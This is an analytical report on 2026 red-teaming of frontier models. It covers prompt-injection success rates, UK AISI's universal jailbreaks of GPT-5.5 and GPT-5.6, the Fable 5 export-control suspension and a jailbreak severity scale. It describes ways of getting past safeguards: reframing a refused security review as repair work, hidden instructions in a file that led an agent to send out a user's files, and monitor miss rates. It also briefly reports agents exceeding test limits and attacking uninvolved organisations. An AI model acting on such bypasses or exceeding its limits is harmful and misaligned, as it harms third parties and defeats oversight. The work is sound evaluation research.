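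The professionals had developed their attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran the same attacks on Opus 4.8 and acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to it. The test was therefore adaptive for Opus 4.7 and static for Opus 4.8. Some of the drop in the attack success rate, from 40.0% for Opus 4.7 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, may have come from using attacks designed for the older model. Anthropic does not state whether the safeguards were on while the professionals designed the attacks. If they were off, the 0.5% is the success rate of attacks that nobody had designed to beat the safeguards.

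Two months later, the card for Claude Opus 5 covered the same three kinds of work. The table gives Anthropic's rates with thinking on. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Kind of work (tries per scenario) | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
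| Coding (200) | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Operating a screen (200) | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browser (10) | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, small detectors that check for signs of an injected instruction before the model acts on what it has read. The safeguard in the browser row is "auto mode", which adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions. Auto mode is stronger than the safeguards in the earlier card, so Opus 4.8's rate with safeguards drops from 0.5% to 0.08%.

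Safeguards made a large difference in the browser and almost none when the agent operated a screen, at least for Opus 4.8, so a buyer can't assume the browser result holds for other uses. Repeated attempts again made attacks more likely to succeed. Opus 5 failed on only about one in 180 attack attempts in coding, but an attacker with 200 tries succeeded in almost a third of the scenarios.

The zero in the last column led the news site The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That claim is too strong for the evidence. Opus 4.8 has identical browser rates without safeguards in both cards, which suggests that Anthropic reused attacks its red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7. If so, the attackers had no chance to adapt them to Opus 5. Even for attacks of this kind, a result of 0 in 129 is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in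 up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The result also doesn't cover every way of using Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the test ran. Cowork always uses the probes, but auto mode is optional, and the comparison omits the version with only the probes.

The results changed a great deal when Anthropic improved the attacker. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, an attacker failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Before the May card, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had likewise found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against several older models, and it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic warns readers not to compare these rates with those in earlier cards, since the attacker is new.

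For Anthropic's May card, Gray Swan also ran a week-long contest in which skilled human attackers competed to beat Opus 4.8 and other companies' models in 12 scenarios. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other developers. A similar contest for Opus 5 was still being prepared when its card came out, so the card has no results from human attacks on Opus 5 itself.

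Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Other developers publish less. For GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found a single OpenAI figure, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The previous model scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. This roughly eighteenfold increase is easy to overlook because both scores are close to 1. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still cover prompt injection as a separate topic.

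According to VentureBeat, Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessors but gave no absolute attack success rate. Google's researchers do publish attack studies on Gemini, such as the work on swarms of attacking agents. Meta reports a rate for its guardrail software instead of for a model. On AgentDojo, two of its guardrails together cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%. One of them is a newer version of PromptGuard, which did far worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones in the retest of the twelve defences, so Meta's figure can't be used to predict how well the guardrails would resist an adaptive attacker.

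### Developer and outside figures for the same model

For a few models, both the developer and someone else have published results.

| Model | Developer's figure | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% of attacks in a browser; 1.4% with safeguards | 0.5% of attempts in the Gray Swan competition |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 browser scenarios (7.0%), 10 tries each | 30.66% of browser tasks, up to 64 tries each |
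| GPT-5.5 | Score of 0.963 on known attacks | 20.8% chance of success within 15 tries |
| Gemini 3 Pro | More resistant than earlier models; no rate | 16% of replayed attacks, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.5 is higher than the competition's. Anthropic used an automated attacker that adapted to the model and had 100 tries in each browser environment. The competition covered other kinds of work, took attempts from contestants of every skill level, and usually counted an attack only if the agent also hid it from the user. Selected attacks and more tries raise the rate much further. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within 10 tries and 63% within 100. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote 0.5%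 for Opus 4.5 while a critic quotes 63%, with both figures coming from Gray Swan tests.

The figures for Sonnet 5 are the closest match, because both tests used a browser and both count scenarios or tasks. The outside figure comes from *BrowseSafe++*, which revised its attacks in response to Sonnet 5, while Anthropic ran a fixed set of attacks and allowed fewer tries. The web pages and the software around the model also differed. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and nobody has separated them by running attacks revised against Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's environments. Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Sonnet 5 with auto mode on, but that result also comes from the fixed set.

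Anthropic, a direct competitor, published the outside figure for GPT-5.5, which comes from a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic chose because they worked across several models. On the same test, Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of failing within 15 tries. The set-up didn't obviously favour Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others as customers get them, but Anthropic did decide which benchmark to publish.

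Much of the apparent gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results for GPT-5.5 may come from the number of tries each figure allows. OpenAI's score implies that about 3.7% of attacks succeed, while Anthropic's figure counts success within 15 tries. Anthropic reports both rates for GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% within 15 tries, almost the same as for GPT-5.5, and 3.1% on a single try. If GPT-5.5's single-try rate was similar, the two companies measured nearly the same level of resistance, though on different attacks and different kinds of work.

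The outside result for Gemini supports Google's claim and provides numbers that the claim lacked. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because the replayed set included attacks that contestants had already used successfully on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while nobody in the competition had attacked Gemini 3 Pro. A fair comparison would need new attacks on both models.

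### An outside test of a product on sale

Nearly all these tests used simulated settings, often with the product's own protections removed, but the security firm PromptArmor tested a product that customers could already use. VentureBeat reports that within days of the launch of Claude Cowork in January 2026, PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could get the agent to send a user's confidential files to an attacker. The user had connected a folder containing both the files and the document, and the agent didn't need anyone's approval to send the files. The attack worked with Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

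PromptArmor's result is a demonstration, so it has no success rate to compare with Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in a browser with safeguards. The two results don't conflict, because Anthropic's figure covers instructions on web pages and PromptArmor's attack came through a local file. Cowork ran the agent under restrictions meant to stop data from leaving, but PromptArmor found a route they allowed. A test of the model alone would not have found that route.

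VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to its own browser products, and that companies using the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get the same safeguards. For a company that builds its own agent on the model, the 31.5% is the closer published figure, though the company's software could raise or lower it.

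## UK AI Security Institute tests of OpenAI's safeguards

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the developer's safeguards have to protect everyone else. UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models for cyberattacks, first on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and then on GPT-5.6 before its general release that July. It found universal jailbreaks both times.

### Six hours with GPT-5.5

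OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly malicious requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model, the monitor, checked the replies and blocked any that broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI also reviewed suspicious accounts and allowed more advanced work for security professionals who had verified their identity.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak. It got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify that the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

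AISI gave its own account in a report on the model's cyber abilities, and the summary in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* agrees with OpenAI's account on all these points. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the configuration problem was in the deployed version, whereas OpenAI says it was in the version "provided" to the testers. If OpenAI's wording is exact, customers may have had working safeguards that AISI was unable to test. Either way, AISI had not confirmed that the fixes worked, and GPT-5.5 was already on general release when the blogger Willison (2026) linked to the institute's report on 30 April.

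### Who supplied the queries, the access and the attacks

OpenAI supplied the queries, so the two sides didn't have to argue about whether a request was really forbidden. Uncertainty about this is a common weakness of jailbreak benchmarks. But a developer that picks the queries can lower the measured success rate by choosing requests its safeguards already handle well, or raise it by choosing borderline ones. The jailbreak worked on every query in this test, so a selection that favoured OpenAI can't have hidden much.

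The number of queries matters more, but OpenAI did not publish it. Ten successes in 10 queries are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, while 100 in 100 would put the rate above 97%. OpenAI also does not mention whether the testers tried the jailbreak on queries they had not used to develop it, as CAISI did with its hijacking attacks.

OpenAI also controlled AISI's access and does not describe what the institute's testers could see in the GPT-5.5 test. Someone who can see a filter's decisions will usually find a way past it sooner than someone who sees only refusals.

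AISI supplied the attacks, and its staff are unusually good at finding them. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A typical criminal would probably need longer than six hours to find a jailbreak, though a well-funded group could spend months. Once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating that work.

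### Jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6

AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds on GPT-5.6, with AISI reporting jailbreaks, OpenAI changing the system, and AISI attacking it again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round up to the release, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing programs that exploit them. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, but AISI's seemed to leave GPT-5.6's skill intact on public tests of offensive cyber work.

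This time OpenAI specifies that AISI had grey-box access, meaning that it could read the monitor's written reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' labels as they came in. Real attackers get none of this, so they would probably need longer than AISI did. This access also means that nobody can tell from the hours alone whether GPT-5.6 was harder to break than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

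OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks in the same model, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. It tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of tasks, against 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% result covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about. AISI's testers kept finding others within hours, so the amount of computing used in a search is a poor guide to how thorough it was.

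Four private firms also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI states that it mitigated all their findings before launch. OpenAI makes a weaker claim about the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, saying that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" them. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's own scores for the same models

OpenAI measures its models' refusals in two ways. The first checks how often the model follows OpenAI's policy on difficult requests, both legitimate and forbidden, some taken from real conversations and some synthetic. The second tests the model on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models. Both test the model without the monitor.

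| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows cyber policy, requests from real use | 92.8% | 98.1% | Scored differently |
| Follows cyber policy, synthetic requests | 97.5% | 99.8% | Scored differently |
| Refuses known cyber jailbreaks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| UK AISI's safeguard test | Universal jailbreak in six hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None reported |

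Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Astra is the flagship that followed it in September.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5's resistance to cyber misuse include 97.5% and 57.0%. AISI's result is consistent with both, because a model can handle nearly all difficult requests correctly and still comply with every one of them once an attacker adds the right jailbreak.

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on requests from real use rose by more than five percentage points. The jailbreak score rose by two points, which is within the margin of error. This fits OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the main improvements in GPT-5.6 as changes to the system around the model. For Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself.

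Astra's 91.5% surely reflects some real improvement, but OpenAI explains that the attackers wrote these jailbreaks to beat earlier models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to do badly. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8 also used attacks written to beat earlier models. OpenAI took half the jailbreaks from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, which shows that Astra hadn't just learned one attacker's habits, but not how it would do against attacks designed for it. Astra also did better than earlier models when OpenAI tested it against attackers that adapt over several turns.

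On a deliberately hard set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of dangerous cyber cases.

### Account checks and monitoring

In response to findings like AISI's, OpenAI argues that a successful jailbreak is only one of many steps an attacker must complete to cause serious harm, and that its safeguards can interrupt any of them. If an account triggers OpenAI's cyber monitoring too often, the company may review it, limit what it can do, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban the account. For Astra, OpenAI added a stricter setting that makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that look risky.

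Repeated attempts usually help the attacker, but here they can help the defender by giving the monitor more chances to detect misuse. If the monitor misses 19.4% of dangerous cyber conversations, as in OpenAI's test, and each miss is independent of the others, it would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. Someone developing a jailbreak by trial and error might well lose their account before finding one.

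The assumption of independence is weak, because a universal jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again, and AISI's jailbreaks evidently got forbidden replies past it. OpenAI does not publish how many malicious accounts it catches, how quickly it catches them, or how often banned users return under another name. It also doesn't say whether its account checks applied to AISI's testers. Account checks probably stop some attackers, but no public test shows how many.

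Both organisations also caution that outside cyber tests differ from real conditions. According to Digital Watch, AISI noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alerts. OpenAI (2026) notes that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards, in a post prompted by incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of two outside partners' tests. These caveats are fair for tests of a model's capabilities, but they have little bearing on tests of the safeguards themselves. For safeguard tests, the differences that matter are the testers' skill and, for GPT-5.6, the inside information they received.

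### GPT-6 Astra

A jailbreak of Astra would be more useful to an attacker because Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Yet OpenAI reports no test by UK AISI in the safeguards section of Astra's system card. AISI's list of publications includes one study that names Astra, but it covers attacks the model carried out in simulations without authorisation and gives little evidence about whether a user can jailbreak it. AISI may have tested the safeguards without publishing the results. It describes its work with OpenAI as voluntary, so neither side has to produce a public result for each model.

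OpenAI again brought in four private red-teaming firms to test Astra. The firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, but both the criteria and the firms' access seem to have changed since GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6, an attack passed the first screening if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, testers had to show that an attack got the model to do things the policy forbids, and OpenAI then checked how much of its skill the model kept on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI doesn't mention giving them the monitor's reasoning, which the firms testing GPT-5.6 had received.

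OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal policies, and they did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. These jailbreaks may not have met the criteria OpenAI set for the outside firms. Still, a buyer who read only the outside firms' result would have a better impression of Astra than OpenAI's own testing supports.

An outside test of Astra's biology safeguards shows how much the results depend on the choice of requests. OpenAI reports that Astra replied safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests and 97.0% of those with both legitimate and harmful uses. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used requests that it had judged a model should refuse. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of these, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap between OpenAI's and SecureBio's results may come from disagreement about what a model should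 refuse. The stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests, letting through 95.3% instead of 99%.

### Testing again after the last change

Developers have good reason to fix a jailbreak at once, but the fix creates a new version that the earlier test doesn't cover. AISI tried to test the new version of GPT-5.5 but couldn't. It found jailbreaks in every version of GPT-5.6 it tested before the release, and OpenAI reports no round after the last fixes in which AISI failed to find one. AISI's work did not certify the product that customers received in either case.

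OpenAI checked its fixes on Astra by replaying old cyber jailbreaks, trying systematic variations on established attacks, and searching for new techniques. On ExploitBench, the first two methods produced no exploits that counted. Only the search for new techniques found jailbreaks that worked. OpenAI then made further changes in response, and was still testing them when it published the card.

OpenAI reports that the launch version of GPT-5.5 blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns, but this statement does not cover AISI's jailbreak. It also covers only known attacks, so it amounts to a static test of the final version.

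The configuration problem with GPT-5.5 suggests that testers first need to know they have the same system as the customer. The private firms testing GPT-5.6 used a special connection that OpenAI says mirrors the product. Testers could check this by repeating a few attacks through an ordinary account. Even then, one model name can cover several configurations. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card a day after its release to describe the safeguards for its programming interface, which other companies use to build products.

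No tester can keep up with every small change, and a developer shouldn't wait for a new test before fixing a known vulnerability. A published result is still useful if it identifies the version tested and lists the changes made since, so that a buyer can judge how much of it still applies. After a substantial change, testers need time to try new attacks as well as repeat the old ones.

Developers can also reuse safeguards that were tested on an earlier model. When OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range in September 2026, it gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The new models are better at refusing known cyber jailbreaks on their own, at 79.8% and 87.5% respectively, but AISI had found universal jailbreaks for the surrounding safeguards in every round of testing and expected to find more.

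## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to change its safeguards while the model stayed on sale. Two months later, a much narrower way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took that model off the market for nearly three weeks. The people involved largely agree on what Fable 5 did but disagree on whether it was a failure, and they had no agreed definition that could have settled the question.

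### Launch and suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public.

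Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block cybersecurity requests they classify as potentially harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin, which it made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In theory, someone who got slightly past the classifiers would then still reach only harmless material.

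According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. That total includes Anthropic's staff, so it doesn't show how many hours outsiders spent. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that no safeguards were perfect and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

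UK AISI had a jailbreak that sometimes worked. According to a description quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), two more days of testing extended it so that an agent would sometimes carry out several malicious steps. Anthropic said on 12 June that the jailbreaks it knew of had produced only harmless replies or minor findings. Anthropic may have considered AISI's result minor, or may not yet have received it.

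At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. US export rules treat giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export even if that person is in the country, as Kahn explains in *Fix this code* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

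### Amazon's finding and Amazon's interests

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had given Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work, it complied, and it had to find the flaws to repair them. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs by hand, in several steps.

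This account comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She writes in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes, because a script that tests a repair may have to try the attack the repair is meant to stop.

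Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models through its cloud service. Taking Fable 5 off the market therefore hurt Amazon too, which makes it less likely that Amazon exaggerated the finding for commercial gain. But Amazon also develops competing models, so its interests were mixed. Kahn reports that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first told Anthropic what it had found.

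### The government's reasons

The directive did not explain the security concern in detail, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. News reports give the clearest version of the government's case. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak giving Fable 5 "Mythos-level capabilities". SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that Amazon's researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that attackers could use.

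If the bypass did release those capabilities, the government had good reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A small gap in such a model's safeguards could do more damage than a large gap in a weaker model's. That could also explain why the government acted against Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5, in which UK AISI had found a much broader jailbreak.

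Export controls were still a poor remedy. A bypass works equally well for an American attacker, and the directive would have let Americans keep access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass.

Politics may have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had inflamed tensions with the White House, where officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her professional standing is strong, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the controls. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, so her review was less independent than one by someone acceptable to both sides would have been.

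### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Moussouris went further and denied that the behaviour was a bypass. Defenders routinely need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she argued that Anthropic couldn't block this without making the model worse at defence. In an open letter, about 100 security professionals called for an end to the controls and argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is weaker evidence about the Amazon finding, since Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the report.

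Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's test were easy to find, but leaves open whether the technique also works on harder ones. Testing whether it unlocked Mythos-level capabilities would require using it with Fable 5 on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such capabilities, but its post doesn't describe a test of this kind. The government's claim has the same gap, because tests on code with publicly known or planted flaws can't show that Fable 5 had abilities other models lacked.

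The exploit demonstration also fits badly with Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work. In early July, Anthropic published a list of cyber uses that puts repairing simple or known flaws among the harmless uses its classifiers should allow, and developing exploits among the high-risk uses they should block. By that list, Fable 5 should probably have refused to write the demonstration, even if many other models would have written it.

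### What Anthropic changed

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In the public statement that Gold quotes, he did not say which test the model had passed.

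Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This is a static result, and Anthropic gives no rate for attackers who revise the technique. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This outside support is useful, but it was reported without a success rate, an attempt budget or a description of the attacks.

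The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and after the model returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for stopping defenders' work. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the change mainly prevented Fable 5 from supplying the information and did little to keep it from an attacker.

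Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before general release, with Anthropic staff available to help. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and provide computing power for government research. It also set up a public programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

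Meanwhile, the government was becoming involved in other releases. Gold reports that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its five grades are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each grade is several times more serious than the one below it. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds the scores to get a provisional grade. The table applies the measures to what Anthropic, Moussouris and the government have said about Amazon's finding.

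| Measure | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up even experts beyond what existing tools allow | None, according to Anthropic; large, if the government was right |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Worked on several flaws; wider reach unknown |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs little effort or skill with language models | Simple request, then several manual steps |
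| Discoverability | Is public or very easy to find | High: the press described it within days |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Amazon's finding would therefore be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account. On the government's account, it would have scored highly for both capability gain and discoverability, and could have reached one of the top grades. Both sides could have seen from the scale that they needed to establish whether the jailbreak produced any capability gain, although the scale would not have ended the dispute in June.

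The assessor may raise the provisional grade but not lower it. One permitted reason for raising it is that the developer cannot fix the problem soon. That could have applied here, since Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, although her reason was that it was useful.

A jailbreak's score on the scale can change over time. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have helped attackers greatly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

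This makes sense for estimating harm, but it means that a developer's jailbreaks can become less severe on the scale because a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The developer's product is no safer, and a customer who relied on the developer's claim that the model refuses such requests was still misinformed.

Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, but not OpenAI, as collaborators on the scale. The Frontier Model Forum later released a similar framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The framework scores four comparable measures from zero to three and also gives the most weight to capability gain. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and that it advises against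 relying on that version before then.

Both scales leave open who does the scoring. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor, though it notes that little about it is public. But it also describes the company as trying to set rules for the whole industry. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to fix them. A shared scale could narrow those disputes, but a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models could still understate the capability gain.

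### What should count as a failure

Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is compatible with Amazon's finding. A model could have a different weakness for every forbidden request and still have no universal jailbreak, because no single method would work on them all. An attacker would then need to find a new method for each request, which takes longer and gives the developer more chances to notice. The claim is therefore useful for judging how much effort an attacker would need, but it doesn't mean that the model always refuses.

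A later outside test also found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines one as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding the first one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,000.

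None of FAR.AI's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic and its standard as a minimum, so the result doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak that a more skilled attacker would find. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every version of GPT-5.6 it tested before release, and expected to find more.

A rule that penalises failure could define it in at least three ways, and whether Fable 5 failed depends on the definition. Under the broadest, a model fails whenever a user gets it to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Fable 5 failed by that definition, since Anthropic accepts that the technique got the model to do a task its safeguards normally block, although it places that task within the safety margin. Every other model on sale would probably fail too, as Anthropic argued when it warned that the government's standard would halt new releases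 across the industry. The definition would also penalise cautious developers, because blocking more harmless requests creates more opportunities to bypass a block.

A rule could instead count only universal jailbreaks. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have passed on the evidence available in June, and GPT-5.5 would have failed in April. This definition is easier to test once the rule fixes a set of requests and a threshold, as FAR.AI did. But it would miss a narrow jailbreak that unlocked a single very dangerous ability, such as taking over one widely used system.

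The third definition depends on whether the jailbreak gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. It comes closest to the harm that worried the government, and a narrow jailbreak can meet it. It is also the hardest to apply quickly, because someone has to compare the jailbroken model with other models and tools on tasks difficult enough to separate them. Officials may need to act before that comparison is finished, so the rule could allow a short suspension, provided it also specifies who will run the comparison and what result would end the suspension. The June directive, as Anthropic describes it, didn't specify either.

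## Tests that reached real organisations in 2026

Settling the Fable 5 dispute would have required testing the model's abilities with its safeguards off or bypassed. During several tests under similar conditions in 2026, AI agents attacked companies and individuals who had no part in them. In one case, nobody told the victims for at least six months.

### Why testers want the filters off and the network on

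All these incidents happened in capability tests, which measure what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards hold. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, an agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. If the agent fails with the developer's filters on, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter stopped it, so nobody knows how much damage an attacker could do after getting past the filters. Results with and without filters can differ widely, as they did in OpenAI's CyberGym tests of GPT-5.6.

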